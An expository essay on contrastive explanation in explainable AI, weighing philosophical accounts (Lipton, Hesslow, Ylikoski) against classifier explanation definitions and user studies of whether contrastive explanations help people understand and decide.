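| Model | Medical biographies | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

T5 probably differs because it writes its answer as a word from its whole vocabulary, while the other two models have an output for each class. T5's score for "nurse" may partly reflect whatever makes any occupation a likely next word, and subtracting the score for "surgeon" removes that. This fits Yin and Neubig's results, and Eberle and colleagues also conclude that contrastive explanations are particularly useful for models that generate text.

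They also asked people to mark the evidence in 100 of the medical biographies. Some answered questions such as "Why is this person described as a nurse?", and others answered questions with a foil, such as "Why is this person described as a nurse rather than a physician?" Three people marked each biography for each version of the question. They marked an average of four words with a foil and eight without one. In a surgeon's biography, for example, "medical degree" counted as evidence only when there was no foil.

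Eberle and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between the two versions of the question ranged from 0.4 for physicians to 0.73 for dentists, about the same as among people who answered the same version. The models' explanations matched the human ones about equally well with or without a foil, with differences of at most 0.06. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively, which counts against the claim in Miller's survey that people ask only for contrastive explanations.

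The experiment is weaker evidence on that point than it seems. The instructions for the plain question listed all five occupations, so people may have looked for words that set a nurse apart from the other four. Van Fraassen would say the question already had a contrast class. The instructions for the contrastive question also told people to leave out words that supported the foil, which may be why they marked fewer words.

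The comparison with the models also hides some differences between explanations with and without a foil. Before measuring agreement, Eberle and colleagues cut each model's list to the number of words that people had marked, so a foil could not shorten the model's list independently of the people's. Two rankings of a whole text can also correlate strongly even if the top word changes. In one biography of a nurse, the most important word was "worked" without a foil and "abortion" when the foil was a surgeon.

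The two kinds of explanation were more alike when the model was confident, especially for RoBERTa. This agrees with what Eriksson and colleagues found for images. Eberle and colleagues add that their classes may have been too few and too different for the foil to matter much. Dentists and psychologists have little in common, so little cancels when one class score is subtracted from the other, whereas much of what makes a dog look like a beagle also makes it look like a foxhound.

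## Whether accounts built on two cases and on causes fit one classified input

Lipton modelled the difference condition on experiments that compare two cases, one with the effect and one without it. But someone who asks why a bird is a pelican rather than a seagull has only one case, that bird. The condition also concerns causes and histories, whereas a classification follows from a rule. Either mismatch might mean the condition lends little support to the definitions computer scientists have built on it.

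### One thermometer, one particle

Lipton himself points out the first mismatch, admitting that his model "only works smoothly" when there are two actual instances. His difference condition requires a corresponding event that is absent in the case of the foil. A rise in temperature plainly explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer whose temperature failed to rise. Similarly, a field explains why a particle passing through it swerved rather than moving in a straight line, although nobody is comparing that particle with another that met no field.

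The condition handles Lewis's trip well, even though he couldn't visit both Monash and Oxford. Each university could have sent its own invitation, so we can look for one from Oxford and find that there wasn't one. Mercury can't rise and fall at once either, but the thermometer also has only one temperature, so there is no second temperature that could have risen but didn't. The pelican's description likewise has a single entry for "pouch", with no separate entry for the pouch it would have had, or lacked, as a seagull.

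### A second case as a stand-in for the first

Lipton's solution starts from an ideal experiment. To find out what causes paresis, experimenters would compare Smith, who has it, with himself in a possible world where he stays healthy. Nobody can observe that world, so a doctor instead looks for a similar person who really is healthy, such as Jones, to serve as a *surrogate* for the healthy Smith.

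Lipton thinks contrastive questions often work in the same way. People ask why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, but they want to know what would have been different about Smith if he hadn't got it. The underlying contrast is between Smith with paresis and Smith without it. These exclude each other, which explains why "rather than" seems to imply incompatible alternatives even though both men could have fallen ill.

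If this is right, the question about a single instance is the basic one, and comparing it with a second case is an indirect way to answer it. The ideal experiment is easy to carry out on a classifier, because we can delete the pouch from the pelican's description, leave the rest unchanged and run the program again. Lipton suggested that adding a counterfactual component might extend his model to the mercury and particle examples, but he didn't develop the idea. Altering an input and rerunning the classifier is one way to develop it.

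However, the comparison with Jones also determines what we hold fixed. With only one bird, we need another way to decide which of the pelican's features stay the same. Methods that look for the smallest change hold fixed as many features as they can while still changing the classification. That is a reasonable substitute, but it depends on how we measure the size of a change, whereas the similarities between Smith and Jones are matters of fact.

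### The case for comparing real objects

Germund Hesslow gave real comparisons a larger role. In his 1983 account, what we explain is a difference between objects, such as why one barn burned down when others didn't. Even "Why did this barn burn down?" then contains a comparison that the questioner has left unstated. Ylikoski lists five places where Hesslow thought the comparison could come from:

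- similar objects, such as other barns of the same materials and with the same use
- the same object at an earlier time
- a theoretical ideal, such as economists' perfect market or the healthy organism in medicine
- what somebody expected to happen
- how somebody ought to have acted

If we compare the pelican with seagulls in general, we don't have to choose one seagull. The five descriptions that fit rule 2 share only two features, small size and the lack of a pouch, and our pelican has neither. Hesslow requires that adding the factor to the other objects would give them the property. The pouch meets this requirement, because the classifier will label any of the five seagulls a pelican if we give it a pouch. Large size doesn't, because a seagull that we make large instead will belong to neither class. So the pouch explains why our bird is a pelican while the seagulls aren't.

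A real case can also settle a question that imagined cases leave open, such as whether a dark pelican would need a white body or a grey wing to complete the change into a seagull. If the questioner points to a seagull with a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing, the relevant difference is body colour.

Hesslow's own list makes it hard to require that the compared objects be real, though. Nobody can examine a theoretical ideal, and someone who expected the classifier to say "seagull" may have no other bird in mind. We could treat the expected seagull as an imaginary object, but then the comparison no longer needs a second actual case.

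His requirement also doesn't suit a question about this pelican, because it concerns what would happen if the seagulls had a pouch, not what would happen if the pelican lacked one. Removing the pelican's pouch wouldn't make it a seagull, because it would still be too large. A feature can therefore account for the difference between a pelican and a group of seagulls even if changing that feature alone wouldn't turn the pelican into a seagull.

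### One explanation or two

Ylikoski accepts the surrogate proposal and draws a stricter conclusion from it. In his version of the example, John has paresis and his brother Tom doesn't. Ylikoski argues that the actual foil is John's not having paresis, and that mentioning Tom is just a convenient way to indicate it. He grants that people can sensibly ask about compatible alternatives, but he thinks we have to restate such questions with an incompatible foil before we can answer them.

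Gijsbers instead calls the question about the two men a "contrast of parallels", which needs two explanations. He requires that the two cases have the same possible outcomes, that their actual outcomes differ, and that the same generalisation explains both. A question can name two individuals without being such a contrast. If only one person can win an essay competition, "Why did Jones rather than Smith win?" needs a single explanation, because one application of the rule that the best essay wins explains both Jones's win and Smith's loss.

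The same is true of some programs. If a program picks one applicant for one job, asking why it picked Alice and not Bob is a single question, even though it mentions two people.

We have to explain why Jones stayed healthy if there are two questions, but not if he is only a surrogate. People probably ask contrastive questions in both senses, and a doctor treating Smith has less reason to care about Jones than a doctor comparing patients does.

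Gijsbers adds that an answer must contain a contrast that matches the one in the question. Suppose Adam ate the apple because he was hungry. If the question is why he ate it rather than leaving it, the answer means that he was hungry rather than not hungry. If the question is why Adam ate it rather than someone else, the answer means that Adam was the hungry one. Neither answer fits the other question. Likewise, "this bird has a pouch and that one doesn't" answers a question about two birds, and answering a question about one bird takes a further step.

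*Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"*, a 2022 post on a University of Turku blog, explains when we can take that step. The writer's friend bought a house and the writer didn't. The friend has a "real job", while the writer is a poor philosopher. This explains the difference only if the friend would not have bought a house as a philosopher. They also wear shoes of different colours, but the friend would still have bought the house if he or she had worn red shoes, so shoe colour doesn't explain the purchase. Comparing two people can suggest what to test, but a difference between them explains the outcome only if the matching counterfactual about one of them is true.

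### How the definitions supply the missing case

The definitions for classifiers make up for the missing bird in different ways. Miller uses a hypothetical setting of the same causal model, in which some variables have other values. (In his preprint, he keeps the word "surrogate" for an event that really happened in another situation.) Methods that search for minimal changes use an altered copy of the input. Geibinger and colleagues start from a definition for two given instances, S and S′, and look for the smallest formulas θ, θ′ and χ such that

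S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ P ∧ ¬Q and S′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬P ∧ Q.

They get the reasons version for a single instance by leaving out S′. Some instance must still fit the reason for the foil, but it doesn't have to be identified.

Leaving S′ out has a cost. The program can now use whichever seagull has the shortest description, which is why its answer for the pelican included an unnecessary grey wing. Suppose we supply the pelican's nearest alternative as S′, a small seagull with no pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing. The two-instance definition then gives

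θ = pouch

θ′ = ¬pouch ∧ small

χ = white ∧ webbed.

This answer has one feature too many for the reasons version, but it is the one selected here because the reason for "seagull" has to be true of S′, which has no grey wing.

In work from November 2025, Koopmann and colleagues define explanations of why one given individual in a knowledge base belongs to a class when another given individual doesn't. This is a contrast of parallels in Gijsbers's sense. The knowledge base's statements about particular individuals form its *ABox*, and an *ABox entailment* is a statement about an individual that follows from the ABox and the general rules together.

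In their example, applicants get an interview if they are qualified and have published in a journal. Either leading a research group or having funding is enough to be qualified. Alice has published in a journal, leads a group and has funding. Bob has published, but not in a journal, and has neither a group nor funding. If we explain the two outcomes separately, we might say that Alice got an interview partly because she leads a group, and that Bob would have needed funding. These answers are hard to compare because they rely on different ways of being qualified.

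Koopmann and colleagues line the answers up with a *pattern*, which is a set of statements with variables in place of names. One pattern for this example has two parts:

- **Common:** x has published in y.
- **Differing:** y is a journal, and x has funding from z.

If we fill in Alice, her journal and her funder, the statements are all true and together prove that she gets an interview. If we fill in Bob, the place where he published and an invented funder, the statements describe what would have earned him an interview. Bob already satisfies the common part but lacks the differing part.

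We can apply this method to the birds if we treat each feature value, such as "no pouch", as a class. The definition uses one class for both individuals, so we have to ask why some other bird is a seagull when our pelican isn't. The table shows the answers for three seagulls, all small and without a pouch. For Koopmann and colleagues, the table uses the smallest possible differing part.

| Comparison seagull | All differences from the pelican | Geibinger and colleagues: special to the seagull | Koopmann and colleagues: differing part |
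|---|---|---|---|
| White body, webbed feet, no grey wing | pouch, size | no pouch, small | no pouch, small |
| White body, webbed feet, grey wing | pouch, size, wing | no pouch, small, grey wing | no pouch, small |
| Dark body, unwebbed feet, grey wing | all five features | no pouch, small, grey wing | no pouch, small, grey wing |

The seagull in the top row is the pelican's nearest alternative. Comparing the pelican with the dark seagull gives a different answer, whichever method we use. The dark seagull's grey wing helps explain why it is a seagull, because without the wing it would belong to neither class. But the wing is irrelevant to why our pelican isn't one, since the pelican's white body and webbed feet could take the wing's place.

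So a comparison with a real second bird misleads when that bird qualifies for the foil in a way the first bird can't. The full list of differences is always enough to change the class, since making all the changes turns the first bird into an exact copy of the second. But some of those changes may be unnecessary, which we can check by testing whether part of the list would be enough. For the pelican and the dark seagull, the pouch and the size are enough.

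Koopmann and colleagues describe a similar problem. Suppose all professors are qualified, and qualified people get a job offer if someone nominates them. Alice is a professor with a nomination. Bob is qualified, but he isn't a professor and has no nomination. An explanation that uses only the facts stated about Alice suggests that Bob lacked both a professorship and a nomination. If the explanation can also use what follows from the rules, it puts "qualified" in the common part and leaves the nomination as the only difference, so it doesn't imply that Bob needed to be a professor.

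A second individual also holds constant only what it shares with the first. Koopmann and colleagues tested their program on 81 knowledge bases in two groups, choosing the second individual at random from those that belonged to at least one of the same classes as the first. The common part of the answers averaged 0.45 statements in one group and 0.34 in the other. They think the answers were simple because many of the ABoxes were simple, but it also seems that an arbitrary second case often holds very little constant.

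### What "cause" can mean for a classification

When the computer in our example displays the word "pelican", that event has a causal history of the kind Lewis described. Its causes include the bird's description, the power supply and whoever started the program. But the fact that the description satisfies rule 1 doesn't arise at any particular moment, and no series of events leads up to it.

Ylikoski distinguishes causal explanations from constitutive ones. We explain why a glass broke by citing earlier causes, but we explain why it is fragile by citing its molecular structure, which *constitutes* the fragility rather than causing it. For this glass, being fragile consists in having that structure. Ylikoski counts both answers as explanations because both describe how one thing objectively depends on another. Both can also be contrastive, since even in the constitutive case only some facts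 about the structure make the difference between being fragile and not.

He adds that things can be fragile in different ways, so explaining the fragility of one glass doesn't explain fragility in general. Similarly, one seagull may satisfy rule 2 because of its grey wing and another because of its white body and webbed feet.

The pouch *constitutes* the bird's satisfying rule 1, much as the glass's structure constitutes its fragility. No fault could stop a bird with a pouch from satisfying a rule that requires only a pouch. The pouch also helps to *cause* the computer's display, but a fault could make the computer display "seagull" instead, just as someone could catch a falling glass before it breaks.

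A structural causal model uses the same equation for both relations. This is usually harmless because both support the same counterfactual. Without the pouch, the bird would not satisfy rule 1 and the computer would not display "pelican". The distinction matters when the program malfunctions, because the rules then can't explain what it displayed. It also matters for interventions, because we can imagine forcing the display to read "seagull" without changing the bird's features, but we can't make the bird satisfy rule 2 without changing them.

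Replacing causes with logic also loses an advantage that Lipton saw in causal theories. They don't let us explain a cause by deducing it from its effect, while purely deductive theories do. Rule 1 makes "pelican" and "has a pouch" equivalent, so each entails the other, and we can't tell from logic alone which explains which. Definitions for classifiers avoid this problem because their explanations use only input features.

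In a knowledge base, classes and features aren't separate in this way. The definition in Koopmann and colleagues therefore allows the useless answer that Alice got an interview and Bob didn't. They exclude it by requiring answers to use only facts that are explicit in the ABox. This works in their example, but an explicit fact can still be an effect of what it is meant to explain. Suppose the ABox includes the fact that Alice has an interviewee's badge, and the knowledge base has a rule that everyone with such a badge has had an interview. The badge would then count as a reason for the interview, although she got the badge because of the interview.

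A proof from the badge would also pass Mahmood and colleagues' test, so someone who wants causes still has to decide which statements can serve as reasons.

### Explaining the output and explaining the bird

"Why is this bird a pelican rather than a seagull?" can also be a question about the bird itself. A biologist would answer by describing the bird's ancestry. A pelican that lost its pouch in an accident would still be a pelican, but our classifier would no longer label it one. "Without its pouch, it wouldn't be a pelican" is therefore true only of the classifier's output. Geibinger and colleagues offer their rules only as classification criteria, so their explanations concern the output.

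The two kinds of explanation can run in opposite directions. If a program diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever, then for a patient who has flu, the fever explains the diagnosis, but the flu explains the fever. A pill that lowered the patient's temperature would change the diagnosis without curing the flu. Comparing the patient with a healthy person wouldn't separate the two explanations, because the healthy person has neither the fever nor the flu.

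Sometimes, however, an output determines the fact it describes. If a bank lets a program decide who gets a loan, explaining why the program refused an applicant also explains why the bank did, but not whether the applicant would have repaid the money. The network that predicted law students' grades didn't determine those grades. Raising a student's exam score in the input changes the prediction, but it doesn't show whether she would have earned better grades.

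We can also ask why a classifier has the rules it has. Ylikoski treats regularities and laws as another kind of thing to explain, using more basic laws and mechanisms. For a trained classifier, the explanation lies in its training. For example, the classifier that mistook a real 6 for a fake because of a grey edge pixel had learned from fakes that often had such pixels. Training happens over time and has its own causes, and we can train a second classifier on different data and compare the two. Lipton's condition applies to that comparison as it does to the one between Smith and Jones.

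## Which foil is meant, and whether people are helped

The definitions so far take the foil as given, but someone using a program often just types "Why?" or clicks a "Why?" button. In conversation, the setting usually makes the foil clear, and a speaker can stress a word to make it clearer, but a button conveys neither the setting nor the stress. The person may also have no particular alternative in mind. Someone then has to choose the foil, and a wrong choice can produce an answer that is accurate but doesn't address what the person wanted to know.

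This seems to have happened in an experiment that Winikoff (2026) describes in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*. BDI agents are programs that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. One of them controlled an imaginary robot that flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with flipping the pancake by throwing it, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to be flipped, which matters equally for both methods. Participants preferred the full explanation in this case, and Winikoff suggests that they may not have expected the robot to throw the pancake. Anyone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake then rather than waiting would have needed to know that it was ready.

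### How context selects the alternatives

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, treat explaining as a kind of conversation. They agree with van Fraassen that people understand "Why P?" relative to a set of alternatives, and that this set depends on the setting and on the questioner's interests. Their formal model shows how those interests affect which cause a helpful speaker mentions:

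1. The listener knows that P is true but is unsure what caused it, and gives each possible causal story a probability.
2. The listener also has a decision to make, and the reward for each action depends on which story is true.
3. Hearing "P because A" rules out every story in which A is not a cause of P.
4. The speaker chooses the answer that will lead to the best decision, after subtracting a cost for long or complicated answers.
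5. The listener knows that speakers choose in this way, and so also learns from what the speaker leaves out.

The value of an explanation *m* is the improvement it makes to the listener's expected reward:

Goodness(m) = Σₐ π(a | m) R(a) − Σₐ π₀(a) R(a).

Here R(a) is the reward for action *a* given the true story, π(a | m) is the probability that the listener chooses *a* after hearing the explanation, and π₀(a) is the probability without it.

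In one of their examples, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. The fire needed both the thatch and the drought, but Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, doesn't know this. He considers four explanations equally likely: the thatch alone caused the fire, the drought alone did, the fire needed both, or either would have been enough. Replacing his roof has a reward of 0. Keeping it has a reward of −1 if thatch is a cause of such fires and 1 if it isn't.

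"Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, and each rules out one story. But they affect Bob's decision differently. His expected reward for keeping the roof is −1/2 before he hears anything, −1 after he hears about the thatch, and −1/3 after he hears about the drought. Suppose he takes the answers literally and tends to choose the better action without always doing so. If we set the model's rationality parameter to 1, he replaces the roof with probability 0.62 when he has no answer, 0.73 when he hears about the thatch, and 0.58 when he hears about the drought. The thatch is therefore the more helpful cause to mention. (A perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof in all three cases, so neither answer would improve his decision.)

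This model covers only the selection of a cause, but what the questioner is trying to do may also help identify the foil. For example, a refused loan applicant who plans to apply again probably wants to know why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it.

For cases where the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants to do, Harding and colleagues imagine a "manipulation game" in which the listener picks a variable to alter and scores if that changes whether P is true. This makes "not P" the default foil. In our pelican example, only altering the pouch scores. This default suits a listener with no particular alternative in mind, but not one who expected a seagull.

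Step 5 shows why a hidden foil can mislead people. In another example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before. Charlie is cross, and Bob asks Alice why. She replies, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but he can now infer that the birthday wasn't, since Alice would have mentioned it. If a program leaves out a factor because the fact and the foil share it, people who don't know which foil the program used may likewise conclude that the factor played no part. A program that guesses the foil should therefore state its guess.

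### Ways of choosing the foil

The safest method is to let the user name the foil, as Winikoff recommends. This requires some effort from the user, and the program must be able to recognise the foil they name.

Many programs instead use the second most probable class or the one that needs the smallest change. Both are easy to find, but they depend on which classes the classifier treats as similar. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, object that these foils may not match what people had in mind. In the earlier scoring example, the runner-up to "pelican" was "seagull", which is the wrong comparison for someone who expected a crow. The runner-up is a better guess when people and the classifier tend to confuse the same classes, as they may with beagles and foxhounds.

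Buçinca and colleagues propose predicting what the person would have answered and using that as the foil. The prediction requires data on people's unaided decisions, but they suggest that in medicine the foil could instead be the treatment that existing guidelines recommend.

Winikoff offers a way to avoid choosing a foil. In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that Ann, whose office also has coffee, is out, and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the foil is borrowing a colleague's card, only two parts remain: the agent had its own card, and it prefers to use its own. When the user names no foil, the program finds every action that could have replaced the actual one, works out the answer for each, and combines the answers. It therefore omits a fact only if it is irrelevant to all the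 foils.

The combined answer can be much longer than an answer for one foil. Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations for 1,000 randomly generated agents. The median length of the contrastive explanations levelled off once the full explanations had more than about ten parts.

With only two classes, only one foil is possible. In several of the studies below, a program either approves or refuses a loan, so these studies test whether a contrastive format helps people, not whether a program can find the right foil.

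### Whether people ask for contrasts and prefer them

Arguments for contrastive explanation often conflate four claims: that people ask contrastive questions, prefer contrastive answers, understand more from those answers, and make better decisions with them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a person might, for example, like a short answer that teaches them nothing.

As evidence for the claim about asking, Miller's survey cites Lim and Dey's 2009 studies of context-aware applications, which respond to things like a user's location or activity. The studies found that "Why not?" was a common question. This shows that people often want to know about an outcome that didn't happen, but not that every "Why?" has an unstated foil. Newer work mostly assumes the claim. Buçinca and colleagues and Winikoff both cite it as a reason for their designs, but their participants received explanations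 without having to ask. The people who marked evidence in biographies for Eberle and colleagues were explaining, not asking, so that experiment doesn't test the claim either.

Winikoff tested whether people prefer contrastive explanations to full ones. He recruited participants online and kept 104 of 161 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks or rated trust inconsistently. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. Each participant read about three situations involving the pancake robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The two groups that received explanations also rated them similarly for quality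 and level of detail.

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked laypeople to rate six types of explanation for written scenarios, including a refused loan and a medical diagnosis. Three were contrastive, comparing the person with a hypothetical version of themselves, with their own past, or with somebody else who had received the opposite decision (a two-instance contrast). Contrastive explanations were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand, and ratings varied with the person and the situation. The study measured which explanations people preferred and how understandable they found them, but not whether they could use them.

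*iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more favourable result. It used language models to turn the output of existing explanation methods into advice for students whom a classifier predicted would pass or fail a course. Different versions of the advice followed different theories of explanation, including contrastive ones. In a test, 114 university students chose one of the new explanations over the original output 89.5% of the time. They rated the contrastive version 4.18 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.59 for the original output.

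But the students rated the versions based on other theories about as highly. One of the original methods, Dhurandhar and colleagues' search for pertinent positives and negatives, was also already contrastive. The students therefore seem to have liked the clearer presentation more than the contrast. Swamy and colleagues also report that contrastive explanations led to some of the largest improvements in performance, but they simulated these improvements by changing the students' data to match the actions the students said they would take.

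People can like contrastive explanations and still find them demanding. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants supervised a system that steers a ship away from collisions. They welcomed explanations comparing the proposed manoeuvre with alternatives, and one said a comparison made the system's proposal easier to accept. But they also reported a higher workload, probably because a contrastive explanation, though it may be shorter than a full one, still adds information to process.

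### Whether people understand more

Evidence on understanding is weaker and mostly self-reported. Winikoff asked participants how well they understood each system. The contrastive group gave significantly higher ratings than the full-explanation group in only one of the six situations (*p* = 0.041). If the explanations made no difference, six independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

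Winikoff also describes an earlier study of self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary answers to "Why?", but they did help people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss. This may be because judging responsibility involves asking what someone could have done instead.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) studied loan decisions and found that counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the outcome, generally lowered people's understanding of the interface. The type of assistance significantly affected how well people understood the information about the AI and the explanations, but not how well they understood the loan details.

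In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data-protection law requires of explanations, experts also disagreed about whether contrastive explanations of credit decisions were easier to understand. One expert understood the individual features well but had trouble with the explanation model. The participants agreed that it would help to say what a contrastive explanation is and how the program had selected the examples.

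Trust is easier to change than understanding. In Winikoff's experiment, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the figures were 3.67 and 3.17. But neither group differed significantly from people who received no explanation. In two situations, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none. Contrastive explanations may therefore do better partly because they avoid the harm done by long ones. Winikoff regards both systems as trustworthy, so greater trust was appropriate here, but his experiment doesn't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a faulty system.

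### Whether people decide better

Buçinca and colleagues tested decisions directly by asking participants to choose the best of seven exercises for each fictional person they read about. One of these people, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The AI suggested pilates, and the predicted foil was resistance training. The contrastive explanation was that pilates would do more for her flexibility, though resistance training might build more muscle. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and its usual indoor group setting.

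They predicted the foil and built the explanation as follows:

1. An expert in kinesiology (the study of human movement) chose exercises for a set of fictional people. From these choices, a program learned how much weight to give to an exercise's intensity, its match with the person's goals, and its match with their preferences.
2. The program learned a second set of weights from choices that laypeople had made without help.
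3. For each new person, the foil was the exercise that scored highest with the laypeople's weights, excluding the one the AI suggested.
4. The program compared the two exercises using the expert's weights, by calculating

   Δ = w ∘ g(x, fact) − w ∘ g(x, foil).

Here g(x, y) lists how well exercise *y* suits person *x* in each respect, w contains the expert's weights, and ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Positive entries in Δ favour the AI's suggestion and negative ones favour the foil.
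5. The language model GPT-4 put the differences into words.

Step 4 is a score difference like those used to explain neural networks, except that the foil comes from a model of people instead of from the network.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 adults in the United States for the experiment and kept 628 after excluding people who, for example, answered too fast or too slowly. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions. Participants all completed five tasks without AI, then 14 in their assigned condition, then five more without AI. The researchers set the AI to be right in 10 of the 14 tasks. In earlier trials, unaided people had been right about 30% of the time.

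The table shows how well people did in the last five tasks, adjusted for their performance in the first five, and how often they had followed the AI when it was wrong:

| Condition | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, participant's own answer as foil | 43% | 59% |

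People who had seen contrastive explanations with predicted foils did significantly better afterwards than people who had seen ordinary explanations (*p* = 0.02). The standardised difference was fairly small, at 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). This is good evidence that contrastive explanations can help people learn a task, at least for a few minutes. Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasted, or whether it would extend to professionals or other tasks.

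While people were using the AI, however, contrastive explanations did not improve their decisions. People chose correctly 58% of the time with ordinary explanations, 56% with predicted foils and 57% with their own answers as foils. Contrastive explanations also did not protect them from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who used it were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same tasks.

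The design made these mistakes hard to catch. Whenever the AI was wrong, it suggested the wrong answer people were most likely to choose, and the predicted foil was the next most likely wrong answer. A participant comparing the two therefore never saw the correct exercise. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing what happens when the foil is better than the AI's suggestion.

The effect of the choice of foil is also uncertain. Predicted foils led to more learning than random ones, but the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09). Even a random exercise usually met some of the person's needs, so the random foils were not very bad. The predictions could also have been better, because the program used one model for everyone even though people's choices varied widely.

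Using a participant's own answer as the foil did not produce significantly more learning than an ordinary explanation, possibly because participants who agreed with the AI had no foil and so received an ordinary explanation. Participants in this condition also had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice. They felt less competent, less connected to the AI and less free to choose than those who saw a predicted foil. This doesn't count against letting users name a foil when they want to, because choosing to ask "Why not resistance training?" is different from having every answer corrected.

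How competent participants felt in the experiment did not correlate with how much they learned, so we can't use people's impressions to measure the benefit. The benefit also varied between people. Those who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking got 52% right after seeing predicted foils, while those who scored low got 42%.

### What a foil can hide

Leaving out what the fact and the foil share makes an explanation shorter, but the shared part may be what a person most needs to know. Suppose a bank's program looks only at an applicant's income and postcode, and has flagged some postcodes as risky:

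| Income | Postcode | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| High | Not flagged | Standard loan |
| High | Flagged | Expensive loan |
| Low | Not flagged | Small loan |
| Low | Flagged | Refusal |

The program refuses an applicant with a low income and a flagged postcode. If she asks why it refused her rather than offering her the expensive loan, the answer is her low income. The answer leaves out her postcode because people who get the expensive loan have flagged postcodes too, so she may conclude that her postcode played no part in the decision. But with the same income and a different postcode, she would have got a small loan. If most people in the flagged postcodes belong to one ethnic group, the answer leaves out possible grounds for a complaint.

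A defender of contrastive explanation can reply that the answer was never meant to cover everything, and that the applicant can ask another question. This works here. If she asks why she didn't get the small loan, the answer is her postcode, and if she asks about the standard loan, the answer is both features. But she has to know that these other decisions were possible and have a reason to ask about them. The bank, or a program that always picks the most similar class, may have chosen the first foil for her.

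The bank could reduce the risk without relying on her to ask again. Winikoff's method of combining the answers for every possible foil would include both her income and her postcode. Geibinger and colleagues' paired reasons would include the flagged postcode as shared context even if the only foil were the expensive loan. The bank could also add the ordinary sufficient reason for the refusal, which contains both features.

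Naming a foil can also expose a factor that a plain explanation hides. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines a program that rejects a loan applicant and gives his short employment contract as the reason. This wrongly suggests that a longer contract would have been enough, when biased historical data would have led the program to reject him for his ethnicity anyway. McDonnell points out that the contract can't be the whole answer to why the program rejected him *rather than accepting him*, because changing it would not have led to acceptance. The pelican's pouch and size are similar, since either one is enough to rule out "seagull". The foil reveals the second obstacle only if the answer has to include everything that would need to change, as a targeted minimal change does.

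Some factors remain hidden whichever of the four decisions the applicant names as the foil. Suppose she is 65, and the bank charges everyone over 60 an application fee, whatever the program decides. Comparing the decisions wouldn't reveal this, because she would have paid the fee with any of them. She would have to ask about the fee itself, for example why she paid one when a younger applicant didn't, which is a two-instance question.
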